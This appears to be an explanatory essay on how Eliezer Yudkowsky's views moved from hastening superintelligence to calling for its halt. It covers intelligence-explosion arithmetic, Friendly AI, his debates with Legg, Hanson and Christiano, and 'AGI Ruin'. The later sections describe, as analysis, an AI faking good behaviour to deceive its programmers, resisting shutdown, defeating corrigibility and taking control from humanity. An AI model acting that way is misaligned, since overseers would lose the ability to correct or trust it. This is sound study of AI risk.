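# Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of view, from hastening superhuman AI to calling for its shutdown

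## 1996 to 2000: why he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 1996, at seventeen, he urged humanity to create minds smarter than humans as fast as it could. By 2023, when he wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he expected that building such a mind under anything like the conditions of that time would kill everyone on Earth.

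Both positions rest on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. He argued that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own intelligence. The improved machine would then find more to improve, and would soon leave people far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The explosion would produce a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work.

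Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), also circulated as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He expected the means to exist within thirty years and asked whether people could guide events so that they would survive. For Yudkowsky, the Singularity was the point at which smarter-than-human minds come into existence and we can no longer predict the future.

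In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he borrowed a book of Vinge's from the library, read the passage on the Singularity, and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he had a web page, "Staring Into The Singularity", which he announced to a mailing list on 18 November 1996 as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). He meant the page to convince readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. It also included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

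### The speed-up arithmetic

The essay opened with a short calculation, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto her blog. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years. Researchers do the work behind each doubling, so a doubling really costs two years of work. Now let AIs as able as human researchers do that work, running on the computers they are improving. After two years the computers are twice as fast and the AIs think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

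2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so the total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. In theory, computing speed becomes infinite four years after AIs match human researchers. Yudkowsky put the date at 2021 and said he would like to bring it about sooner.

Yudkowsky was still revising *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) in May 2001, so some of its wording may be later than 1996. The arithmetic dates from 1996. Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, gave a version of it in a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He used a doubling time of eighteen months, which makes the sum three years. He put computers of the day at 10^12 operations per second and the human brain at 10^17. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen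 and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years. Adding the three years puts the Singularity in the mid-2020s; he wrote "approximately 2025".

A finite sum requires some strong assumptions. One is that a computer with the brain's raw power could match a human researcher, but someone also has to know what program to run. Another is that only thinking takes time. Factories and experiments take time too, however fast the designers think. If each new generation of chips took three months to manufacture, there could be at most four doublings a year. That sixteenfold annual growth would be extraordinary, but it would never reach infinity.

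The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes k times as much work as the last, the total becomes 4/(2 − k) years for any k below 2. That is the original four years when k is 1, and eight years when k is 1.5. When k is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. Finally, the calculation assumes that physics sets no limit on how fast a computer can run.

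Yudkowsky did not take the numbers very seriously. In the letter he called his arguments "totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic, because bacteria multiplying in a dish do not outweigh the world in four days, but also too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

He did take seriously the idea that intelligence could be used to improve intelligence. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) pointed out that an Internet executive and a hunter-gatherer have the same brain and differ only in knowledge and culture. He expected that technology would soon let people alter the brain itself or build a better one. By this time he was relying less on faster chips than on a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and rewrites its own code.

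The philosopher Max More, a founder of the transhumanist movement known as Extropianism, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would jump straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a smarter program can make its own code more efficient, and that more efficient code makes it smarter on the same hardware. This process would stall if each round of improvement yielded less than the last, but accelerate if each yielded enough to make the next possible. He expected a stall well short of human level, while the program could not yet understand its own architecture, followed by "a sharp snap upwards" that would carry it past humans without stopping.

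He also made a point in More's favour, that all humans have about the same level of intelligence, which might mark a barrier that every mind runs into. He answered that humans do not redesign their own brains, so they are weak evidence about a program that can redesign itself. This is a fair reply, but it only removes a reason to expect progress to stall at human level. It does not estimate how much each round of improvement would yield, and his argument depends on that. Yudkowsky labelled the page a series of educated guesses and repeated several times that More could be right.

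### The moral argument for haste

Yudkowsky's reasons for hastening an intelligence explosion were separate from the reasons for expecting one, since a person could expect it and still dread it. He thought nobody knew the real meaning of life, so the interim one was to create a mind that could find it.

The fullest statement of this argument is a reconstruction he published in 2008. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, set out the reasoning of "Eliezer1997" as part of *Yudkowsky’s Coming of Age*, a series that uses his own history to illustrate irrational belief. He was therefore picking out his mistakes. He also warned that memory is fallible, that he did not trust his assembly of the old pieces, and that rereading his early writings was too painful. In his reconstruction the steps are these:

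1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, all outcomes have a utility of zero. Building a superintelligence is then no worse than doing anything else, and this case drops out of the calculation.
3. If it has one, humans have argued about it for thousands of years without success, and it takes a superintelligence to settle the matter.
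4. So we should build one. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity is saying either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, in which case the objection defeats itself.

Texts from the time support the main points. In 1998 Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless and wrote that this possibility makes no difference to where one should put one's effort. In the September 1998 message, he recalled having been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" being his word for superintelligences) and that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

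He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these darker outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%. He also asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. He considered this steadiness a strength because it let him weigh arguments calmly, but it also meant that almost nothing he could learn about the danger would have changed what he did.

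The cancelling step in the argument is valid. If p is the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, the expected value of any action is p times its value in that case, plus (1 − p) times zero. The second term is the same for every action, so it cancels when actions are compared. In 2008 Yudkowsky noticed that the step would work equally well if, in the case where no outcome is better than another, every outcome had a utility of 100 instead of zero.

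The argument has problems in the case where life does have a meaning, because it then needs a superintelligence both to discover what is right and to do it. The idea that it would discover what is right has some support. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999, revised 2001), Yudkowsky observed that virtually everyone he could look back on, including his own past selves, would have got the deep questions wrong, and it is reasonable to think that a much smarter mind would do better. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another piece from the 2008 series, he recalled also reasoning that he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee.

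But all of this concerns understanding. A good con artist understands honesty and trust very well, and uses that understanding to rob people. To conclude that a mind that understands morality will act morally, one must also assume that moral truth motivates any mind that grasps it, whatever that mind wanted before. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had assumed this without noticing.

The two cases also leave out a third. Perhaps no moral truth is built into the universe, but the survival of their children still matters enormously to human beings. Outcomes would then not all be worth zero to the people deciding whether to build the machine, and a superintelligence need not share their concern. If q is the probability of this case, L is what humans would lose, r is the probability that moral truth exists and the machine follows it, and G is the gain if so, then building the machine is worth r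 × G − q × L compared with leaving it alone. Only the case where nothing matters drops out of the comparison. The decision therefore depends on q and L as well, but Yudkowsky's argument implicitly took q to be zero. His question about dying for something greater has the same gap, because humanity might also die creating something worthless. Yudkowsky later gave the argument up.

### The race against nanotechnology

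His other reason for haste was the danger of nanotechnology, in the sense that the engineer Eric Drexler had popularised, of machines that build things molecule by molecule. In January 1999 he predicted in *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that its first applications would be entirely destructive and that someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. He saw quick success in AI as humanity's main hope. He expected one outcome or the other by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

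Yudkowsky (1999) turned this into a strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document from 1999 and 2000. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough intervened. His middle estimate for nanotechnology had been 2012, but recent advances had moved it to 2010 or earlier. He gave 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). On these estimates, AI would arrive at least ten years after nanotechnology. He thought money and effort could speed up AI enough for it to arrive first, but that uploading was too far behind, and he set a target of 2005 to 2010 for a working seed AI.

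Yudkowsky's forecast of catastrophe was vaguer than his dates. He imagined rival organisations rushing to build nanoweapons, using them for blackmail or attack, and fending off others who tried to seize them. He believed that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that had kept the Cold War from becoming open war, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise and could not find an account of the stages the technology would pass through. No such weapons had appeared by 2010, and critics later cited this failed prediction as a reason to doubt his others.

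In the *Principles* Yudkowsky argued against slowing nanotechnology down instead of hastening AI. Sooner or later, he wrote, somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and the only choice was which came first. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of nanotechnology would spread to other technologies, including AI. He also objected that people would die during any delay. About 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped that a superintelligence would end death. In the *Plan* he went further and told supporters to be ready to fight any regulation of AI and, if it passed, to evade it by moving the project to Australia or even China if necessary.

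People on the mailing lists objected. Billy Brown, quoted in Yudkowsky's reply *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), protested that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had put a good deal of thought into avoiding grey goo. In August 1999, Yudkowsky had argued in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, and that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience". A correspondent who signed as den Otter answered that a superintelligence has a will but need not have a conscience, and that it is much more dangerous than nanotechnology because goo is stupid, while a superintelligence can keep inventing new ways through your defences.

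Yudkowsky responded that it makes little difference whether a planet is vaporised or only burned. He then conceded that he might not be worrying enough about the abuse of AI, and that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that early versions of AI would not be intelligent enough to be a threat and that the final ones would be too intelligent for anyone to control.

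Den Otter had found the weak point in the race argument, which was that it depended on the moral one. The race was worth winning only if a superintelligence was likely to be better than a nanotechnological war, and Yudkowsky thought it was because he expected a superintelligence to be ethical. In the *Plan* he compared actions by how they changed the chances of "nanowar" and of "Singularity". He did not separate good Singularities from bad ones, and he wrote that humanity could not risk being picky "at all" about which kind it got. But if one kind also ends in human extinction, reaching AI sooner may only replace one cause of extinction with another.

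### The Singularity Institute

The *Plan* called for a nonprofit to fund and house the work. Yudkowsky guessed that the nonprofit would need around $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with one programmer writing a new programming language while he himself worked on the AI. He was very reluctant to found it himself, because he saw building the AI as his job and thought someone else would be better at running an organisation.

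The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, was founded in July 2000 to create a seed AI that would improve itself until it could, as the *Plan* put it, "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky soon marked much of the document as obsolete. He had imagined an open-source project with an industry around it, modeled on Linux and the Web. But he now believed he understood seed AI well enough to build one with far fewer resources, and the institute intended to do it with a small private team. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he thought.

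## 2001 to 2021: from building AI quickly to solving alignment first

By the summer of 2001, Yudkowsky no longer counted on a superintelligence being good of its own accord. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told programmers that they would have to design benevolence into it. He called the result "Friendly AI", an AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions help people and do not harm them. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI pursue goals compatible with human survival and welfare.

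Yudkowsky required that a solution not depend on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because such tricks would fail as the AI improved. Designers also should not assume that they could hold the AI back by force. Ideally, the AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

Yudkowsky kept some of his old optimism. He imagined a sceptic describing an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the story works only because everyone who hears it recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. If an AI fully understood whatever lets people make that judgement, he suggested, its designers might not have to compromise at all. Like the moral argument for haste, this argument relies heavily on the AI's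 understanding.

Yudkowsky did not slow down either. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 2001 forecast that the institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. On a mailing list that October, Yudkowsky described his estimate as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. In another message, he put a 90% probability on the years 2005 to 2020 and called a date of 2050 absurd. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, and by 2020 the institute had built no such AI.

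### The optimization process

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing a paper that contrasted blind natural selection with intelligence, which can look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky's plans for AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult for human engineers.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, part of the 2008 series on his own errors, Yudkowsky says that a science fiction story he never finished changed his mind. Its plot involved a physical effect that forces a certain outcome to happen, along with whatever earlier events lead to it. The effect has no mind and did not evolve, but it produces unlikely results, as human intelligence and natural selection do. He asked what the three had in common and concluded that each is an "optimization process", which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what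 is possible.

An AI of this kind has two main parts. One is a model that predicts what each possible action would lead to. The other is a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The AI chooses the action *a* with the highest expected score:

sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Greater intelligence improves the predictions P and the search through possible actions, but it does not change U. Suppose U counts paperclips. If the AI learns everything about ethics, it can predict more accurately what people will condemn and how they will try to stop it, and it will use those predictions to make more paperclips.

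This defeats the moral argument for haste, which had assumed that a mind able to discover what is right would then do it. Even if moral truth exists and the machine finds it, the discovery goes into P, and someone still has to put it into U. In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, without being convinced that a superintelligence could devote the future to making something like paperclips. Now he could see how such a superintelligence would work.

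He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. To the extent that the design was coherent, he thought, it would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably this is because a machine that had yet to learn its purpose would collect whatever was useful for any purpose.

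Roko, a commenter on the essay, objected that some minds, including his own, do not work like this, and that he had seen no evidence that minds turn into such optimizers as they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise expected utility. The objection matters for predicting what a particular AI will do. But the moral argument for haste depended on every superintelligence being ethical, so a single coherent design for one that is not ethical refutes it.

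The date of the change is uncertain. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) placed it in late 2002, but he also admitted that he was unsure of the order of events or even the years. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI dated its own shift to alignment to around 2003.

### The new rule and Shane Legg's objection

Yudkowsky drew a lesson from this that went beyond correcting one design. He had argued carefully for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, and that risk would have killed him. He decided that only one policy could have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He stopped saying that he was ready to write code.

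He still intended to build the AI himself, but now thought the theory of how to make it safe had to come first. Garfinkel quotes a recruitment page, apparently from 2005 or earlier, in which Yudkowsky expected a handful of brilliant programmers at the institute to build it, using a deeper theory than the one he had published.

Shane Legg, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, challenged this order of work in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that anyone who tries to solve safety without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on finishing it first would lose the race and have no effect on the future. He said most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of safety was nuts. He would rather someone launched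 a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would.

Yudkowsky replied that "Do the right thing" describes the whole machine, so safety is not a module added to an AI. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall and asked, "Who are you trying to negotiate with?" He said that being short of time, or having rivals who are worse climbers, does not make the wall lower.

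A little algebra shows where they differed. Suppose a team spends some years on safety and then builds its AI. Let w be the chance that nobody else has got there first, s the chance that the team's AI is safe, and r the chance that a rival's is. The chance of a good outcome is then

w × s + (1 − w) × r

As an invented example, suppose that r is 1%, that five years of work gives s = 10% and w = 50%, and that twenty years gives s = 90% but w = 4%. The hasty team then has a 5.5% chance of a good outcome and the patient team about 4.6%, so Legg is right. But if a partial solution fails as completely as none, five years of work leaves the team's AI no safer than a rival's. The hasty team's chance drops to 1%, and the patient team has the better chance. The dispute therefore depends on whether partial work on safety buys partial safety, and neither man had data on that in 2008.

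The rule was also less absolute than it sounds. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, wrote that a plan *known* to have a 1% chance of working counts as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps a poor one, and that one should use it if doom were otherwise 99.9% likely. Yudkowsky, who objected to gambling on unknown odds, called this a good reply.

### "A brain in a box in a basement"

Both sides of that exchange assumed that a small group might build the first superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely. He and Yudkowsky debated it on their shared blog in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, and MIRI later published both debates as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In 2011 Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen. In this scenario, an ordinary-looking AI team finds some deep insights, combines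 them with published science, and writes a program clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows.

How many insights would the team need? Yudkowsky's estimate was "about ten more", which he admitted was an intuition, formed by looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asking how much remained to be understood. He had several reasons for thinking the number was small:

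- The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk. The design of the brain must fit in the rest.
- Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans, yet they do no science at all. A small change in architecture, he inferred, can make an enormous difference.
- Neurons fire around two hundred times a second, while a laptop's processor ran at two billion cycles. A program that did what a brain does a million times faster would think for a year in thirty-one seconds.

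The first of these is weaker than it looks. A short recipe can still be very hard to find, and evolution took billions of years to find this one. A brain also needs years of experience in addition to its genes.

Hanson mainly replied that a mind's power comes much more from its content, the large store of knowledge and routines it has picked up, than from its architecture. He compared a mind to a city. You could lay out a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength lies in the people and businesses it already has. He also brought up Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could be used to improve the tools for improving computers. Engelbart's team built the mouse and early hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights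 from a large community of builders and users.

They also disagreed about speed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said this sounded right only for the last stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that the world might then notice the AI after one year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Hanson still accepted that the scenario was possible and that somebody ought to work on it.

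AI has since come to depend on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which only large organisations can afford. Garfinkel argues that this fits Hanson's side better, though he grants that Hanson was not picturing anything like modern machine learning either. I think the score is a little closer than that on one point: -

Yudkowsky had insisted that intelligence is the ability to learn, and he dismissed the projects Hanson had defended, which relied on typing in facts by hand. Today's systems do learn, by applying general methods to vast amounts of text. But Yudkowsky had also expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a human, and the evidence so far is against him on that.

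In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a related debate with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and who expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. They looked for a question on which their predictions differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score, with five of the six problems solved. Yudkowsky had given this outcome more than twice the probability Christiano had, but the success was modest because his stated figure did not commit him to thinking it likely. The results also came from two of the best-funded AI developers in the world rather than from a small project in a basement.

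### Why he did not call for a halt

A halt to AI development would have been another way to answer Legg's objection, because it would have raised w, the chance that nobody else builds superhuman AI first. But Yudkowsky had opposed regulation since his earliest plans, and in the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* he still put a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment".

By 2008 his stated doubts about politics were practical. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared "majoritarian" strategies, which require a political movement, with "local" ones, which require enough talent and money for a particular task. He warned that a majoritarian strategy takes enormous effort and some luck, and that one person's whole life would not be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but much easier than changing global politics. MIRI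 similarly said later that it had long put much more hope in a technical solution because an international halt had looked so difficult to enact and enforce.

The idea that a small team could build AI in a basement probably made a halt look even less useful, though this is an inference. If ten insights and ordinary computers are enough, inspectors have to find every clever team on Earth, and missing one is fatal. They have far fewer places to look if building an AI takes a huge stock of specialised chips.

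So the institute looked for researchers. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said he was trying to gather people who would do the research themselves, more than people who would influence others.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

It influenced other people anyway. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Tallinn became an early investor in DeepMind.

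The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and its major donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, has said that he and Legg used that year's summit to meet Thiel, who became one of their first backers. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI.

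Altman was partly teasing a critic, and both companies had other founders, funders and motives, so his remark is not a precise measure of Yudkowsky's influence. But if it is even roughly right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped cause the race he had told Legg to ignore.

### MIRI's research

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly tried to build communities of people who would think carefully about such risks. In 2013 it turned to what it called Agent Foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should act when it is part of the world it reasons about. The best-known result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The procedure advanced the theory of reasoning but did not provide a way to give a machine a safe goal.

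In 2017 MIRI began a new programme with much more engineering, and the following year it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, so outsiders cannot judge most of that work. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and that they were looking for other plans.

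Yudkowsky had worked for nearly two decades on the principle that safety must come first, but he had no method for achieving it. In November 2021 he wrote that he considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the remaining option was to prepare for a miracle, some development that would show his understanding of the problem to be wrong.

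## 2022: why he came to expect that alignment would fail

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and would not even try very hard. He thought survival was unattainable, so he suggested helping humanity to "die with slightly more dignity".

The April 1 date left readers unsure whether he meant it. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks if it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI explained in the comments that this answer was a joke, as was the title, since MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but that the rest was sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed this explanation. The colleague added that not everyone at MIRI was so gloomy. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had given estimates of the risk from AI that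 ranged from 66% to 98%.

Yudkowsky had once been more hopeful. He recalled fighting hardest when the chance of survival seemed "more around the 50% range", which Garfinkel places around the early 2010s. Now he put it at 0%, rounded from a very small number. MIRI had failed to solve the problem, and he thought Christiano's plans were too complicated to work. He had more respect for Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, but expected this work to produce at best a speculative warning that an AI might be planning to deceive its operators. He predicted that nobody would know how to fix the AI, rivals would be close behind, and the managers would carry on. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

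### Dignity in bits

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the score in bits is

log₂ (p / (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one bit. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, so one bit makes them 2 to 1, or 67%. At 0.01% the odds are 1 to 9,999, and one bit raises the chance only to 0.02%. Hardly anyone would notice the second improvement, but it counts as much as the first. Starting from 0.01%, ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 9%, and fourteen bits would make survival more likely than not.

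This gives people a reason to work on a problem that looks hopeless, provided that their contributions multiply together. That would happen if, for example, survival needed several unlikely things to go right and each project doubled the chance of one of them.

One reader pointed out that maximising expected log odds has a flaw, because it can mean choosing a smaller chance of survival. A sure 0.5% chance, for example, is worse than a coin toss that leaves the chance at either 0.1% or 1%, which averages 0.55%. But 0.1% scores −9.96 bits and 1% scores −6.63, for an average of −8.30, while a sure 0.5% scores −7.64. Anyone maximising expected log odds will therefore choose the sure 0.5%. They might also refuse to find out how the coin had landed, because knowing would lower their expected score without changing the chance of survival.

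The best answer in the discussion compared the situation to that of a gambler with many bets still to come. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling your money and a 49% chance of losing it all has a positive expected return, but if you stake everything on it ten times in a row, you have about a 0.1% chance of ending up with any money. It is better to stake a fraction each time. Similarly, log odds can be a sensible guide while there are many more chances to improve matters, even though the plain probability of survival is what finally counts. The measure is therefore a rule of thumb, and it would give the wrong answer if nobody could do anything more after the coin toss.

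### Desperate schemes

Yudkowsky argued that people who think we are all going to die anyway should not assume that their own long shot will work, even though they may think nothing is lost if it fails. People who make one comfortable assumption go on to make more, he said, and usually do not keep count. Three assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, would leave them planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being the real one.

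He also thought such schemes were usually harmful and took resources from better work. If humanity survived, he expected it would be because the kind of miracle he had hoped for in 2021 happened and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to use it. He opposed lying to keep people calm or to raise money, because nobody would trust the liars when a real chance came. He saw no extreme, unethical act that would save the world.

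Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he pointed out that "dying with dignity" makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, the "outs", could still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish worried that Yudkowsky's criticism was discouraging people from making plans at all, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of it.

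Commenters replied that a card player knows what is in the deck. In real life, people may mistake a bad plan for their only out and ruin better chances they never noticed. It is also much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires a few reckless people could do more harm than good. Ladish had warned against reckless plans, but more people will probably hear the slogan than the warning.

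### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

The April essay contained little argument for its pessimism. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He listed 43 points and called them a "poorly organized list of individual rants", but most of them fit into one argument.

He would have counted it a success to build a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thought the ideas in that textbook would be simple, but that nobody had them yet and there was too little time and room for error to find them in the usual way.

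In item 4, Yudkowsky argued that everyone could not just decide not to build such an AI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. If all the powerful actors held back together, he wrote, this "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it", unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

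Progress in both chips and algorithms would have to stop, because either can make up for a lack of progress in the other. If chips never improved again but better algorithms halved the computing power needed every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years, and many more people can get 100 chips. Yudkowsky mentioned this exception in 2022 but did not propose bringing it about until the next year, when he called for a worldwide halt.

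If holding back only delays the danger, the first developers to have a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act". To show roughly how much power it would take, he gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, which he said he did not advocate. He wrote that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to do much harm would also be too weak to stop other developers.

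The developers therefore have to run an AI that could kill everyone, and it has to be safe the first time. He called this the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but if this AI were unsafe, nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

All the training therefore has to happen while the AI is still too weak to be dangerous, and whatever it learns must carry over when it is much more capable. Yudkowsky expected many faults to stay hidden until then. For instance, an AI would not fake good behaviour until it was clever enough to think of deceiving its programmers. He also expected abilities to improve suddenly, so that many safeguards would fail at about the same time.

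He doubted that good behaviour would carry over because training an AI towards a goal does not give it that goal. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who invented contraception. Training similarly rewards an AI's behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. An AI that wants to help will behave well, but so will one that wants its operators to trust it until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to choose which goal an AI acquires, or how to check afterwards which one it has.

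Capabilities, in contrast, should carry over well. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. In terms of the 2003 formula, experience keeps improving the predictions P, but nothing in the world corrects a utility function U that happened to score well in training. Yudkowsky concluded that capabilities generalise further than alignment. In a new situation, the AI would still be competent but might no longer pursue the goals its makers intended.

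To correct the AI at that point, the developers would need it to be corrigible, meaning willing to let them change it or shut it down. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because, as Yudkowsky put it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compared corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic and then asking it to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might repeat this in training, but the claim would conflict with everything else it had learned. MIRI had tried and failed to write down a coherent description of an agent that lets itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown.

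In the essay, Yudkowsky did not repeat his arguments that an AI's intelligence does not determine its goals and that most goals give it a reason to gather resources. MIRI added an introduction on both points to a later edition.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity, perhaps abruptly, and that no existing alignment plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision. He thought it would be hard to bring about a policy of not building powerful AI, since countries have often failed to cooperate on easier problems. He also agreed that people in a bad position should try to raise the log odds. He gave most of his objections without argument, but several of them directly dispute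 the steps above.

Christiano accepted that there would be a first critical try, but not that people could learn nothing useful before it. He thought researchers could study small examples of alignment failures and test methods on weaker systems, but that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they build something dangerous. In his view, this makes good behavior by institutions much harder, but not the science.

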